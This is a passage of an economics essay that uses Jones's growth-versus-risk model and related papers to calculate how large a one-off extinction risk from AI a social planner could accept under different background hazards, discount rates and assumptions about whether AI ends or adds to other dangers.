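| 0.1% (Stern) | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.54% |
| 0.182% (one in six per century) | 5.0% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.94% |

The background hazard hardly affects the tolerable risk for the planner who discounts at 2%. If the planner does not discount, going from the lowest hazard to the highest multiplies the tolerable risk by about 1,400, though it stays below 1%.

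The difference arises because the hazard matters only when it is large compared with the discount rate. A discount rate of 2% makes the future count as if it lasted 50 years, and a hazard of one in six per century shortens that to 46. Without discounting, only the hazard limits how much the future counts.

The R = 0 column assumes only that the population is stable and that the social planner has no time preference. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives the discount rate for several kinds of decision-maker, including a selfish individual, a family that cares about its descendants, and a social planner. Extinction risk enters all of these rates in full, but births offset individual deaths for the family and the planner. Under the two assumptions, the planner's discount rate therefore equals the extinction hazard.

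They also note that the relevant hazard is the one people believe in, since nobody can observe the true one. If R = 0, a planner's cutoff therefore depends almost entirely on a belief with little evidence behind it.

Houlden says the US and UK governments use discount rates of roughly 2% to 4%, and suggests that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would generally choose less than 1%. But the official rates apply to money, and part of the British rate reflects an expectation that people will be richer later. The corresponding rate for welfare is lower, so the R = 0.5% column may be a better guide to official practice than these rates suggest.

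### Why the tolerable risk stays so low without discounting

With R = 0, the result is close to a simple comparison of two lengths of time.

Faster growth brings people to the ceiling on utility sooner. If humanity survives long enough, the welfare it loses on the way there adds up to 1/0.02 = 50 units at 2% growth and 1/0.10 = 10 units at 10% growth. AI therefore saves 40 units. A year at the ceiling is worth 7 units, so the benefit of faster growth equals about 5.7 extra years at the ceiling.

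What humanity stakes to get those years is its entire future, which lasts 1/h years on average. The tolerable risk is therefore roughly 5.7 divided by the number of years humanity can expect to survive without AI:

- At one in 870,000 a year, it is 5.7/870,000, or 0.0007%.
- At one in six per century, it is 5.7/548, or 1.04%.

The exact figure in the second case is 0.94%, because a species that may die out within a few centuries would not receive all of the benefit.

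This is also why estimates of the natural hazard matter so much here. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1% is at least ten times too high. If he is right, the cutoff at R = 0 falls from 0.54% to 0.06% or less.

### Where the advice reverses

For a given AI risk, the flip point is the background hazard at which the advice changes between building the AI and not building it. In most cases, no flip point falls within the range of published estimates. For example, at R = 2% and any background hazard in the table, a planner would build an AI with a 4% risk and refuse one with a 6% risk.

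A 5% risk falls in the narrow gap between 4.9% and 5.0%. Setting δ* to 0.05 and solving for r gives 2.15%, so the decision reverses at a hazard of 0.15% a year, or 14% per century. Below that, the planner should not build the AI. This reversal should not be taken seriously, because the planner is close to indifferent throughout the range and a slightly different value of life would have a larger effect. Lowering v from 6 to 4.5 raised the cutoff by more than a percentage point.

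At R = 0.1%, the background hazard matters more. For an AI with a 1% risk, the advice flips at a background hazard of 0.095% a year, or 9.1% per century. Ord's estimates imply 0.091% a year and Stern uses 0.1%, so two nearly identical figures lead to opposite advice. The wider range of hazards matters too, because the cutoff is only about half the AI's risk at the lowest hazard and well above it at the highest.

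The answer is clearer with the superforecasters' estimates, which put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Without discounting, accepting that risk would require a background hazard of at least 0.069% a year, but their estimates imply only about 0.008%. At that hazard, the highest acceptable risk from AI is 0.05%, about an eighth of the 0.38% they expect. A planner who believed them and did not discount would therefore refuse to take even a 0.38% risk for an AI that only raised growth. Allowing for the chance that nobody builds the AI by 2100 would strengthen this conclusion.

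### A singularity and the ceiling of one in seven

Even infinite consumption does not change these results very much. If AI brings a singularity on the first day and leaves mortality unchanged, Jones's formula, with the background hazard added, is

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/(R + h)],

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI.

The first factor is the share of maximum utility that people do not yet have. With γ = 2 and v = 6, it is one-seventh. If consumption never grew without AI, the planner would choose between a certain utility of 6 and a gamble on 7, and would accept a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

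The second factor reduces the cutoff because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. A background hazard weakens this effect, because becoming rich immediately is worth more if humanity may die out before slow growth makes it rich. The second factor therefore rises with h, but it cannot exceed 1, so no shared hazard, however large, can raise the cutoff for γ = 2 above one in seven, or 14.3%.

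In practice, the cutoff stays well below that. Over the range from one in 870,000 a year to one in six per century, it rises:

- from 7.1% to 7.5% at R = 2%;
- from 0.7% to 1.8% at R = 0.1%;
- from 0.0008% to 1.2% at R = 0.

For the tolerable risk from AI to reach even 10%, R + h would have to be 4.7% a year. If all of that were background hazard, humanity would have a 99% chance of dying out within a century.

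The ceiling depends on the calibration. It is 7.7%, or one in thirteen, with γ = 3, and 18% with γ = 2 and the lower value of life in Jones's later paper, v = 4.5. In all of these cases, an AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone would be too dangerous, however much wealth it brought and however dangerous the rest of the world was.

### With log utility, other dangers lower the tolerable risk

So far, a higher hazard has made the planner more willing to gamble on AI. With log utility it does the opposite. The cutoff is

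δ* = (g_AI − g₀) / (v × r + g_AI),

where g_AI is the growth rate with AI. Since r appears only in the denominator, adding to it always lowers the cutoff. With growth of 10% and no discounting, δ* falls from 80% at the lowest background hazard to 72% at the highest. At R = 2%, it falls from 36.4% to 34.6%.

Log utility has no ceiling, so a planner with a very long horizon cares mainly about how fast utility rises. It rises five times as fast with AI, which makes the future about five times as good, so the planner would accept an 80% risk of extinction from AI. A higher background hazard lowers that figure because people are less likely to survive until the gap between the two futures is largest. The early years then count for more, when people are not much richer with AI than without it.

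This limits how far the argument of *The Paradox of Doom* applies to the decision to build AI. Growiec and Prettner argue that acknowledging a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. That is true of a precaution that costs money now and saves lives later. Refusing to build AI is different because much of the growth people give up also lies in the future. With γ = 2, the paradox holds at ordinary discount rates, and a more dangerous world makes the planner accept more risk from AI. With log utility, the paradox does not hold, because the lost growth matters most in the distant future and impatience therefore reduces its value by more than it reduces the value of survival.

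Jones uses γ = 1.01 in place of log utility. At his discount rate this makes little difference, since a hazard of one in six per century lowers the cutoff for γ = 1.01 from 35.0% to 33.5%. Without discounting, however, the cutoff at a hazard of one in 870,000 a year is 80% with γ = 1 but only 0.4% with γ = 1.01.

The reason is that γ = 1.01 still implies a ceiling on utility, at 106 units compared with 6 today. Ordinary growth takes about 3,500 years to close half of the gap. A species that expects to last 870,000 years will spend nearly all of them close to the ceiling with or without AI, so it has little to gain from the gamble. A species that expects to last only 550 years will never get close without AI, and the cutoff is 62%. A planner who does not discount would therefore need to know whether utility has a ceiling, and nobody could learn that from data on how people spend their money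 today.

### The peak

The opposite effects for γ = 1 and γ = 2 are parts of the same pattern. In the formula for γ = 2,

δ* = 0.08 / (0.82 + 6r + 0.014/r),

a higher r makes 0.014/r smaller but 6r larger. The two terms are equal when r is 4.8%, where the cutoff reaches its maximum of 5.7%. Beyond that point, any additional hazard lowers the cutoff. It is 5.1% at r = 10% and 3.8% at r = 20%.

When r is low, humanity has a long future in which ordinary growth will make people rich even without AI, so raising r mainly reduces what they would lose by dying out. When r is high, only the next few years matter, and that is too little time for even 10% growth to make people much richer, so raising r further mainly reduces what they would gain from AI.

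The peak also sets a limit similar to the one for a singularity. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, no combination of discounting and shared hazard could justify an AI risk above 5.7%. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10%, so on this calibration other dangers could not justify building an AI that only raised growth.

For other values of γ, the peak occurs at

r = √[(γ − 1) × (1 + (γ − 1)v) × g₀ × g_AI / v].

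This formula is not in Jones's paper, but it follows from his model. With his values for v and growth, it gives the following results.

| Curvature γ | Discount rate r at the peak | Highest cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 0 | 80% |
| 1.01 | 0.19% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 3.0% |

A shared hazard raises the tolerable risk if R + h is below the peak and lowers it if R + h is above the peak. At Jones's R of 2%, all the reference hazards therefore raise the tolerable risk for γ of 1.5 or more, and lower it for log or near-log utility. Jones hints at this in a footnote, saying the effects of lower discounting are "not always monotonic" when growth is finite.

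Growiec and Prettner's results in *The Economics of p(doom)* have a similar peak. For γ = 1.5 and 10% growth, the tolerable risk rises from 0.07% at a discount rate of 0.2% to 0.18% at 3%, then falls to 0.16% at 5%. These levels are far lower than Jones's formula would give, but the shared shape is useful support because Growiec and Prettner used a different utility scale and a different rate of ordinary growth.

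They also say that a small, constant background hazard would not change their results qualitatively as long as the planner discounts the future. That is reasonable for discount rates of 3% or 5%, but less so for 0.2%, the lowest rate they consider, because adding a hazard of 0.18% would nearly double the effective discount rate. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, this would raise the cutoff from 1.0% to 1.8%.

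The falling side of the peak for γ = 2 has little practical importance. *The Paradox of Doom* says that macroeconomic models typically use discount rates of around 5%, which is almost exactly where the peak lies. The curve there is so flat that a hazard of one in six per century changes the cutoff by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The paper also cites an average discount rate of 33% in experiments on individuals, which would give a cutoff of 2.8%, but few people would want a planner to be that impatient on behalf of humanity.

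### If AI also lengthens lives

Other dangers also lower the tolerable risk when the main benefit of AI is longer life. In Jones's baseline case with γ = 2, 10% growth and half the mortality, the cutoff was 29.0%. A shared hazard of one in six per century raises the discount rate from 2% to 2.18% without AI, and from 1.5% to 1.68% with it. The calculation becomes:

- Without AI, U = 7/0.0218 − 1/0.0418 = 296.8.
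- With AI, U = 7/0.0168 − 1/0.1168 = 407.5.
- The cutoff is δ* = 1 − 296.8/407.5 = 27.2%.

The totals use the unrounded hazard of 0.1823%. With Ord's non-AI estimates, the cutoff is 28.1%. For an AI with a 28% risk, the flip point is 0.097% a year, and this time the advice changes from "build" to "do not build" when the hazard rises above it.

One ratio accounts for most of the cutoff. If consumption were already at the ceiling, the cutoff would be the reduction in mortality divided by the total discount rate, or 0.005/(R + h). This is 25% with no background hazard and 22.9% with a hazard of one in six per century. The cutoff falls because halving ordinary mortality is worth less to people who might all die in a nuclear war, just as curing one disease adds fewer years to the lives of patients who are also likely to die of something else.

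The effect is much larger for the planner who discounts very little. Jones's cutoff is 91% for a singularity that halves mortality, because lower mortality reduces the discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future count as if it lasted 2,000 years rather than 182. Adding a hazard of one in six per century changes those rates to 0.73% and 0.23%, and the effective lengths to 137 and 430 years. The future with AI is then about three times as long as the future without it, rather than eleven times, and the cutoff falls to 69%. With Ord's estimates of the non-AI risks, the cutoff is 79%.

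If AI brought a singularity without longer lives, the same hazard would raise this planner's cutoff from 3.1% to 3.8%. Even for a single planner with fixed values, then, whether the hazard raises or lowers the cutoff depends on what AI is expected to provide.

Jones also points out that as the discount rate with AI approaches zero, the value of the future with AI becomes infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. A shared hazard prevents this by keeping the discount rate at or above h. In Jones's limiting case, where time preference minus the birth rate is −0.5%, the cutoff is 99.98% if the hazard is one in 870,000 a year and 74% if it is one in six per century. Only a planner who is confident that humanity would otherwise survive for a very long time should accept nearly any risk in exchange for longer lives.

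These figures depend on Jones's fixed birth rate. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and the population grew no faster than it would have without AI, the total number of years lived would not change, so Jones's planner would see no benefit in longer lives. The cutoff for 10% growth would then return to about 5%, and a shared hazard would raise it slightly.

Jones's simpler example, in which the number of births per year is constant and lifespans double from 100 to 200 years, lies between these cases. Without discounting or other dangers, the cutoff was 50%. If everyone alive begins to live longer as soon as the AI arrives, the population rises steadily for a century and then stays at twice its original size. Relative to a future without AI, the expected number of extra years lived is

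(1 − e^(−100h)) / (100h).

At one in six per century, this equals 0.167/0.182, or 0.914. The future is 1.914 times as good, and the cutoff is 0.914/1.914, or 47.8%. The cutoff falls by only two percentage points, which suggests that most of the drop from 91% to 69% comes from the assumption that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever.

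## What if successful AI removes the other dangers, or makes them worse?

Using a shared hazard means assuming that AI has no effect on nuclear war, pandemics or any other threat to humanity. Growiec and Prettner mention that AI might design vaccines and antidotes, enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets, but that it might also design deadly pathogens or make a nuclear crisis more likely to escalate. In all of these cases, the background hazard depends on whether somebody builds the AI.

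Start with the hopeful case, in which a successful AI ends the background hazard completely and permanently. The planner then discounts at R + h without AI, but only at R with it. Jones and Growiec and Prettner do not calculate cutoffs for this case, but they follow from Jones's formula. With γ = 2, v = 6, growth of 10% with AI, R = 2% and the non-AI hazard of 0.091% a year from Ord's estimates, the steps are:

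- Without AI, U = 7/0.0209 − 1/0.0409 = 310.3.
- With AI, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.
- The cutoff is δ* = 1 − 310.3/341.7 = 9.2%.

When the same hazard was shared, the cutoff was 5.0%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other reference hazards and for planners who discount less.

| Hazard that AI ends, per year | R = 2% | R = 0.5% | R = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.65% |
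| 1 in 14,000 | 5.2% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.091% (Ord without AI) | 9.2% | 17.6% | 48% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.6% | 18.9% | 51% |
| 0.182% (one in six per century) | 13.1% | 28.9% | 65% |

At R = 2%, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 13.1% as the hazard goes from its lowest value to its highest. When the hazard was shared, the same change raised the cutoff by only about a tenth of a percentage point. At R = 0.1%, the cutoff rises a hundredfold.

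### Why patience now favours building AI

The planner who discounts at 0.1% accepts a high risk from AI because removing the non-AI hazard makes the future count for much longer. This planner's future counts as 1,000 years without that hazard and 523 years with it, using Ord's estimate. An AI that ends the hazard therefore almost doubles the value of the future, and doubling it would justify a 50% risk of extinction. For the planner who discounts at 2%, the future counts as 50 years without the hazard and 48 with it, so removing the hazard adds much less.

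If people were already at the ceiling on utility, so that growth had nothing to offer, the cutoff would be simply

δ* = h / (R + h).

The tolerable risk is one half when the hazard equals the discount rate R. It approaches 100% as R approaches zero, however small the hazard is, because a constant hazard makes extinction eventually certain. A planner who did not discount would compare a finite future without AI to an infinite one with it, and accept any risk short of certain extinction.

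Caring more about the future therefore lowers the cutoff if the hazard is shared and raises it if AI removes the hazard. With Ord's non-AI hazard, lowering R from 2% to 0.1% moves the cutoff from 5.0% to 0.98% in the first case and from 9.2% to 48% in the second. A patient planner is protective of the future when it would be nearly as good without AI, but accepts more risk from AI when the future without it would probably be short.

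For very small hazards, this reversal appears only at very low discount rates. At a hazard of one in 870,000 a year, the cutoff falls to a minimum of about 0.5% as R drops from 2% to 0.045%, then rises to 10% at R = 0.001%. The benefit of ending natural dangers therefore matters only to planners who give nearly full weight to people living tens of thousands of years from now.

The curvature of utility also matters less when AI removes the hazard. At R = 0.1% and Ord's non-AI hazard, the cutoff is 48% for both γ = 2 and γ = 3, because almost all of the benefit comes from survival. With log utility it is 92%. At R = 2% the curvature still matters, and the cutoff is 9.2% for γ = 2 and 6.2% for γ = 3. But a removable hazard raises the cutoff whatever γ is, while the direction of a shared hazard's effect depends on γ. With log utility and R = 2%, a shared hazard of one in six per century lowers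 the cutoff from 36.4% to 34.6%, while a removable one raises it to 42.4%.

The one-in-seven limit that applied to a singularity under a shared hazard disappears too. A singularity that also ended a hazard of one in six per century would justify a 15.2% risk at R = 2%, and much more at lower discount rates, because people would have more years to enjoy their wealth.

Growiec and Prettner observe that lowering the background hazard is equivalent to the mortality gains in Jones. This holds in his formula, where ending a hazard of 0.091% a year has the same effect as reducing individual mortality by 0.091 percentage points. Jones assumes that mortality is halved, which is a reduction of 0.5 points, more than five times as much. This is why, at R = 2%, the cutoff is 29.0% for an AI that cures diseases but only 9.2% for one that ends every other extinction risk in Ord's estimates. For an AI that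 does both, the cutoff is 32.2%.

If births fell in line with deaths, the gain from longer lives would disappear, but the gain from preventing extinction would remain.

### The hazard at which the advice changes

The next table gives the flip points for an AI that ends the background hazard, with the equivalent chances per century in brackets. The planner should build the AI if the hazard is above the flip point.

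| Extinction risk from AI | R = 2% | R = 0.5% | R = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025% (0.25%) | 0.014% (1.4%) | 0.0047% (0.5%) |
| 10% | 0.11% (10%) | 0.042% (4.1%) | 0.010% (1.0%) |
| 20% | 0.36% (30%) | 0.11% (10%) | 0.024% (2.4%) |
| 50% | 1.7% (82%) | 0.46% (37%) | 0.098% (9.3%) |

Many of these values lie within the range of published estimates, so the choice of background hazard can now decide the answer.

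Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10%. For an AI with that risk, at R = 2%, the planner should build only if the background hazard is above 0.11% a year. Ord's estimates excluding AI imply 0.091%, so the planner should not build. Using his one-in-six total as the background hazard would count AI twice and raise the figure to 0.182%, which is enough to reverse the decision.

The decision in this example is fairly close, since the 9.2% cutoff is not far below 10%. The lower value of life in Jones's later paper, v = 4.5, would raise the cutoff to 10.5% and reverse the advice. The case for building is much stronger for a patient planner. At R = 0.1%, the flip point for a 10% risk is only 0.01% a year, and Ord's non-AI hazard is about nine times that.

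For a 50% risk of extinction from AI at R = 0.1%, the flip point is 0.098% a year, between Ord's 0.091% and Stern's 0.1%. The two estimates therefore lead to opposite advice, though nobody could tell them apart with evidence. The planner is again close to indifferent, but a 50% risk could be acceptable only if AI would end every other danger, as assumed here.

The superforecasters' median estimates show how much this assumption matters. Under those estimates, a planner who did not discount would reject an AI that only raised growth. If the AI also ended the non-AI hazard of about 0.008% a year, the same planner would accept any risk below 100%, and a planner with R = 0.1% would accept a risk of up to 8%.

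### How much of the danger could AI remove?

An AI that ended every other danger forever would be an extreme case. The table below shows what Jones's formula gives if AI changes Ord's non-AI hazard by different amounts, again with γ = 2 and 10% growth.

| Effect of AI on the non-AI hazard | R = 2% | R = 0.1% | R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends it | 9.2% | 48% | any risk below 100% |
| Halves it | 7.1% | 25% | 50% |
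| No change | 5.0% | 0.98% | 0.49% |
| Doubles it | 0.7% | none | none |

At R = 0, a planner who would accept any risk short of certain extinction to end the hazard would accept at most a 50% risk to halve it. This is because halving the hazard only doubles humanity's expected survival time, while ending it makes that time infinite. The cutoff is therefore near 100% only if AI eliminates the hazard or reduces it to almost nothing. If AI ended all man-made dangers and left a natural hazard of one in 870,000 a year, the cutoff would still be 99.9%.

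Ord's list gives reasons to doubt that AI could do this. Unforeseen risks and "other" man-made risks account for 5.3 of the 8.7 percentage points of non-AI risk per century, and nobody can say how AI would prevent a danger nobody has identified. If AI ended the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war, the environment and nature but left those two categories unchanged, the cutoff at R = 0.1% would be about 20% instead of 48%. At R = 2%, it would be 6.7%.

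One can also calculate how much of the non-AI hazard an AI must remove to be worth a given extinction risk. With Ord's estimate of that hazard, an AI with a 10% risk would have to remove just under 10% of it to satisfy a planner with R = 0, and 19% if R = 0.1%. If R = 2%, removing all of it would not be enough.

### A successful AI that adds to the danger

Now suppose humanity survives the arrival of AI but the world is more dangerous afterwards. The added hazard might come from engineered pathogens, less stable relations between nuclear powers, or the AI itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the "step hazard" of advancing to a stronger model from the "state hazard" of operating a model of a given capability. The step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, and the state hazard accumulates for as long as the model is in use.

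Jones's one-off risk δ is a pure step hazard. If advanced AI also creates a lasting state hazard, that hazard raises the discount rate for the future with AI in his formula, just as a higher risk of nuclear war would.

A small increase is enough to cancel all the benefits of growth. With no background hazard at the start and R = 2%, welfare without AI is 325. An AI that raised growth to 10% and added a hazard of 0.1% a year would give

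U = 7/0.021 − 1/0.121 = 325.1,

which is almost exactly the same. The planner would have no reason to accept any one-off risk for this AI. An added hazard of half that size would reduce the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.5%.

A hazard of 0.1% a year is close to Ord's total for all dangers other than AI, so at R = 2%, AI would have to more than double those dangers before the planner rejected an AI with no one-off risk. A patient planner would reject it after a much smaller increase. At R = 0.1%, starting from Ord's non-AI hazard, an increase of 0.0019 percentage points, or 2% of the hazard, is enough. At R = 0, a 0.5% increase is enough.

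These thresholds are far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of the hazard. A planner who discounts very little and has γ = 2 therefore could not decide whether to build AI without judging whether it would make the world safer or more dangerous overall. The growth benefits are too small in comparison to affect the decision much.

### Growiec and Prettner on mounting risk

Growiec and Prettner study a hazard that increases as an AI-controlled economy grows. They consider an AI that starts out with good goals but will not change them when new dangers become apparent. Rapid growth might then have side effects that nobody corrects. Their examples include nuclear war, the release of a bioweapon, the accumulation of pollutants, and psychological harm to people who no longer have a purpose in an automated world.

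They use two hazard functions, in which C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. In the first, the yearly hazard is

m = ε × ln C.

If consumption grows at a constant rate, this hazard rises by the same amount each year without limit. In the second,

m = m̄ × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1))), with ζ = 0.00005,

so the hazard rises towards a maximum of m̄. For each function, they calculate the largest ε or m̄ at which building the AI is still as good as not building it, assuming no immediate extinction risk. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, their results are as follows.

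| Curvature γ | Largest ε | Largest m̄, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0048 | 8.9% |
| 1 (log) | 0.00087 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | about 0 | 0.0088% |
| 2 | about 0 | 0.000036% |

Tolerance for a mounting hazard depends even more strongly on curvature than tolerance for a one-off risk does. With log utility, the planner would accept an ε of 0.00087, which on their scale means a hazard that starts at about 0.9% a year and rises by 0.026 percentage points each year. By their formula, humanity would then survive an average of only 52 years after the AI takes over. With a γ of 1.5, the planner would accept a hazard of at most about one in 11,000 a year.

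Growiec and Prettner overstate their result for γ = 1.5 and the hazard that rises without limit when they conclude that AI should never be developed. They write in a note to their table that building the AI is still worthwhile if ε is extremely close to zero, below the precision of their calculation. Working through their welfare formula suggests that the threshold is about 0.000004, at which the hazard would start at 0.004% a year and rise very slowly.

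The very low figures for γ above 1 also reflect the very high value that Growiec and Prettner's utility scale gives to a year of life. On that scale, consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence, which puts the second hazard function at 90% of its maximum on the first day and at 99% within about three years. This is almost the same as a constant added hazard, so it is easy to recalculate with Jones's value of life. For γ = 1.5, with Growiec and Prettner's discount and growth rates, the largest acceptable hazard becomes 0.54% a year, about 60 times their figure.

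In Jones's model with γ = 2, R = 2% and 10% growth, a hazard that started at zero and rose by 0.0022 percentage points every year would cancel the benefits of AI. After a century it would be 0.22% a year, slightly above the annual rate equivalent to a one-in-six risk per century. The planner tolerates this higher eventual level because discounting makes later years count for less.

The tolerable risk is also higher if the catastrophe is delayed. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, with γ = 1.5, the planner accepts a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, but a 1.2% chance if extinction would come 50 years after the AI takes over. At a 3% discount rate, losses 50 years away count for 22% as much as immediate ones.

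### Could faster technology make the world safer?

The main theoretical argument that AI would reduce the other dangers comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

Their first model leaves out economics and assumes that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, and that humanity passes through every level in turn. Moving faster reduces the time spent at each level, which reduces the risk there and brings safety sooner if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If the hazard never falls towards zero, humanity is certain to die out eventually at any speed. Stopping progress would leave humanity permanently exposed to whatever hazard existed when it stopped.

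This gives no reason to expect that the hazard will fall. Their second model provides one. A planner can give up some consumption each year in order to reduce the hazard, which is

δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually consume, and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But it also makes people richer, so that an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives are worth more. At first, the planner sacrifices nothing for safety and the hazard rises. Later, the planner sacrifices a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the economist Simon Kuznets's theory that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops.

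Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case with γ = 1.5, a 2% discount rate and 2% growth. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year to match Stern's figure. The hazard keeps rising for about 25 years, then starts to fall, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving all man-made dangers. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

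A planner who cares only about survival would accept a one-off extinction risk from AI of up to 1.1% for the jump of ten years, because the jump multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011. The planner would accept up to about 29% for an AI that permanently raised the growth rate of all technology from 2% to 10%. Humanity would then spend a fifth as long at each level of technology, which would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least four-fifths and raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 92%. Even for an AI that ended all man-made danger immediately, the planner would accept no more than 35%, because in this model humanity has a 65% chance of surviving without it.

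### The conditions behind the optimistic result

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up dangerous and protective technologies equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result does not apply to uneven progress. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger more than speeding up or slowing down research in general. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the rest of technology accelerates, and faster progress can then reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero.

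The wealth effect also requires γ above 1. If γ is 1 or less, even an optimal policy does not reduce the hazard fast enough, and extinction is eventually certain. When γ is above 1, Jones's planner also accepts little risk for the sake of consumption. Wealth is then valuable more because it makes people willing to pay for safety than because it lets them consume more.

Somebody must adopt those measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who chooses the best level of safety spending every year. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal. Competing countries may each prefer to grow and leave others to pay for safety. AI could make that problem worse or make agreements easier to monitor.

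*Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum summary of one of Thorstad's papers, reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the present danger is temporary. He raised another objection, that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version largely answers this, because technology raises the hazard directly. But it still assumes that giving up enough consumption can always outweigh the added danger. If some technology could destroy humanity at a cost anyone could afford, and no amount of spending could prevent it, growth would not lead to safety.

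The result is also weaker if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and it corresponds to Gan's step hazard. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly risk, each discovery is as dangerous as before, and speed doesn't change the total risk. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, perhaps because there is less time to learn from each discovery, faster progress makes extinction more likely.

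This condition is much looser under an optimal policy. With the parameters in their simulation, a brief acceleration would lower the total risk unless the yearly risk rose faster than the fifth power of the speed. But this applies only once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which is still about 25 years away in their simulation. Until then, the stricter condition applies. They also warn that their model makes it unrealistically cheap to protect against several experiments at once with one safety measure.

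In a newer version of the paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth increases both consumption and safety up to that rate, but beyond it, extra consumption comes with less safety. For AI, the important question is whether 10% growth exceeds that rate.

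### Which case is likelier?

The theory gives some reason to expect that a much richer and more capable civilisation would eventually face a lower hazard, but less reason to expect the hazard to fall soon after AI arrives or to fall to zero.

Growiec and Prettner take no position on whether AI would raise or lower the background hazard. They give examples of how it could do either, but no probabilities. They note that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and steer drones, and that the pressure to hand decisions over to AI may be greatest in war, so harm from military AI is more than hypothetical. But weapons that change how armies fight are still far from being able to kill everyone, and the flip points depend only on the chance of extinction.

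Biological risk has the same gap between what researchers can measure and what the formula requires. An experiment could test whether an AI system helps untrained people with laboratory work. Finding no benefit would be reassuring about that system, but it would be weak evidence about an AI powerful enough to raise economic growth to 10% a year. If the benefit were large, researchers would still have to estimate how often a person would use that help to attempt mass murder, whether the attempt could lead to extinction, and how much the same AI would improve vaccines and early detection.

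Growiec and Prettner suggest that the question is secondary, because misaligned AI poses a risk several orders of magnitude greater than any background hazard that AI could remove. They expect humanity to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faces only natural dangers, and perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as long with nuclear and biological weapons. But a one-off risk can't be compared directly with a yearly hazard, which adds up over a long future even if it is small. If humanity could expect to last 10,000 years without AI, having AI end the hazard rather than leave it unchanged would raise the cutoff only from 4.9% to 5.4% at R = 2%, but from 0.6% to 9.6% at R = 0.1%.

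Suppose a planner thinks a successful AI is equally likely to end Ord's non-AI hazard or double it. At R = 2%, the cutoff is 5.1%, almost the same as if AI had no effect on the hazard. At R = 0.1%, the cutoff is 24%, because ending the hazard would lengthen the planner's effective future from 523 years to 1,000, while doubling the hazard would shorten it only to 354. To accept a 10% AI risk at R = 0.1%, the planner would need to see at least a 34% chance that AI ends the hazard rather than doubling it.

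## What if AI can be delayed until it is safer?

Jones's planner must either build the AI now or give it up forever. Many people who worry about AI would prefer to build it later, once it is safer. If delay is possible, the background hazard that matters is the danger humanity would face during the extra years of waiting, which is usually much smaller than the danger it would face over a whole future without AI.

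### State risks and transition risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Gan applies the distinction to AI models. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, while a step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes. Ord calls step risks transition risks in *The Precipice*. Here h is a state risk and δ is a transition risk.

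In an interview with Ord about the book, Fitch concluded that humanity should deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks with care. These aims conflict if AI would end the other dangers, because building it sooner shortens humanity's exposure to them but waiting may make the transition safer.

Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it, which favours waiting. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book *Superintelligence*, includes an objection to this based on the "Great Filter", the idea that some obstacle stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us and is not AI, waiting is more dangerous than it looks. But the obstacle could equally lie in our past, for example if life rarely begins.

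### The best date to build

Houlden mentions a 2021 model by Damon Binder as an alternative to Jones's. In it, humanity can build a superintelligent AI on any date t. If the AI is safe, it ends all other dangers and humanity achieves its full potential; if not, everyone dies. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible, so the model includes neither growth nor discounting of the future.

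Let p(t) be the probability that an AI built on date t is safe. With a constant background hazard, the chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until t multiplied by the chance that the AI is then safe:

e^(−ht) × p(t).

Waiting reduces the first factor at the proportional rate h and raises the second at the proportional rate p′(t)/p(t). Humanity should therefore wait while p′/p is greater than h, and build when the two are equal. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being safe and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 90.09%.

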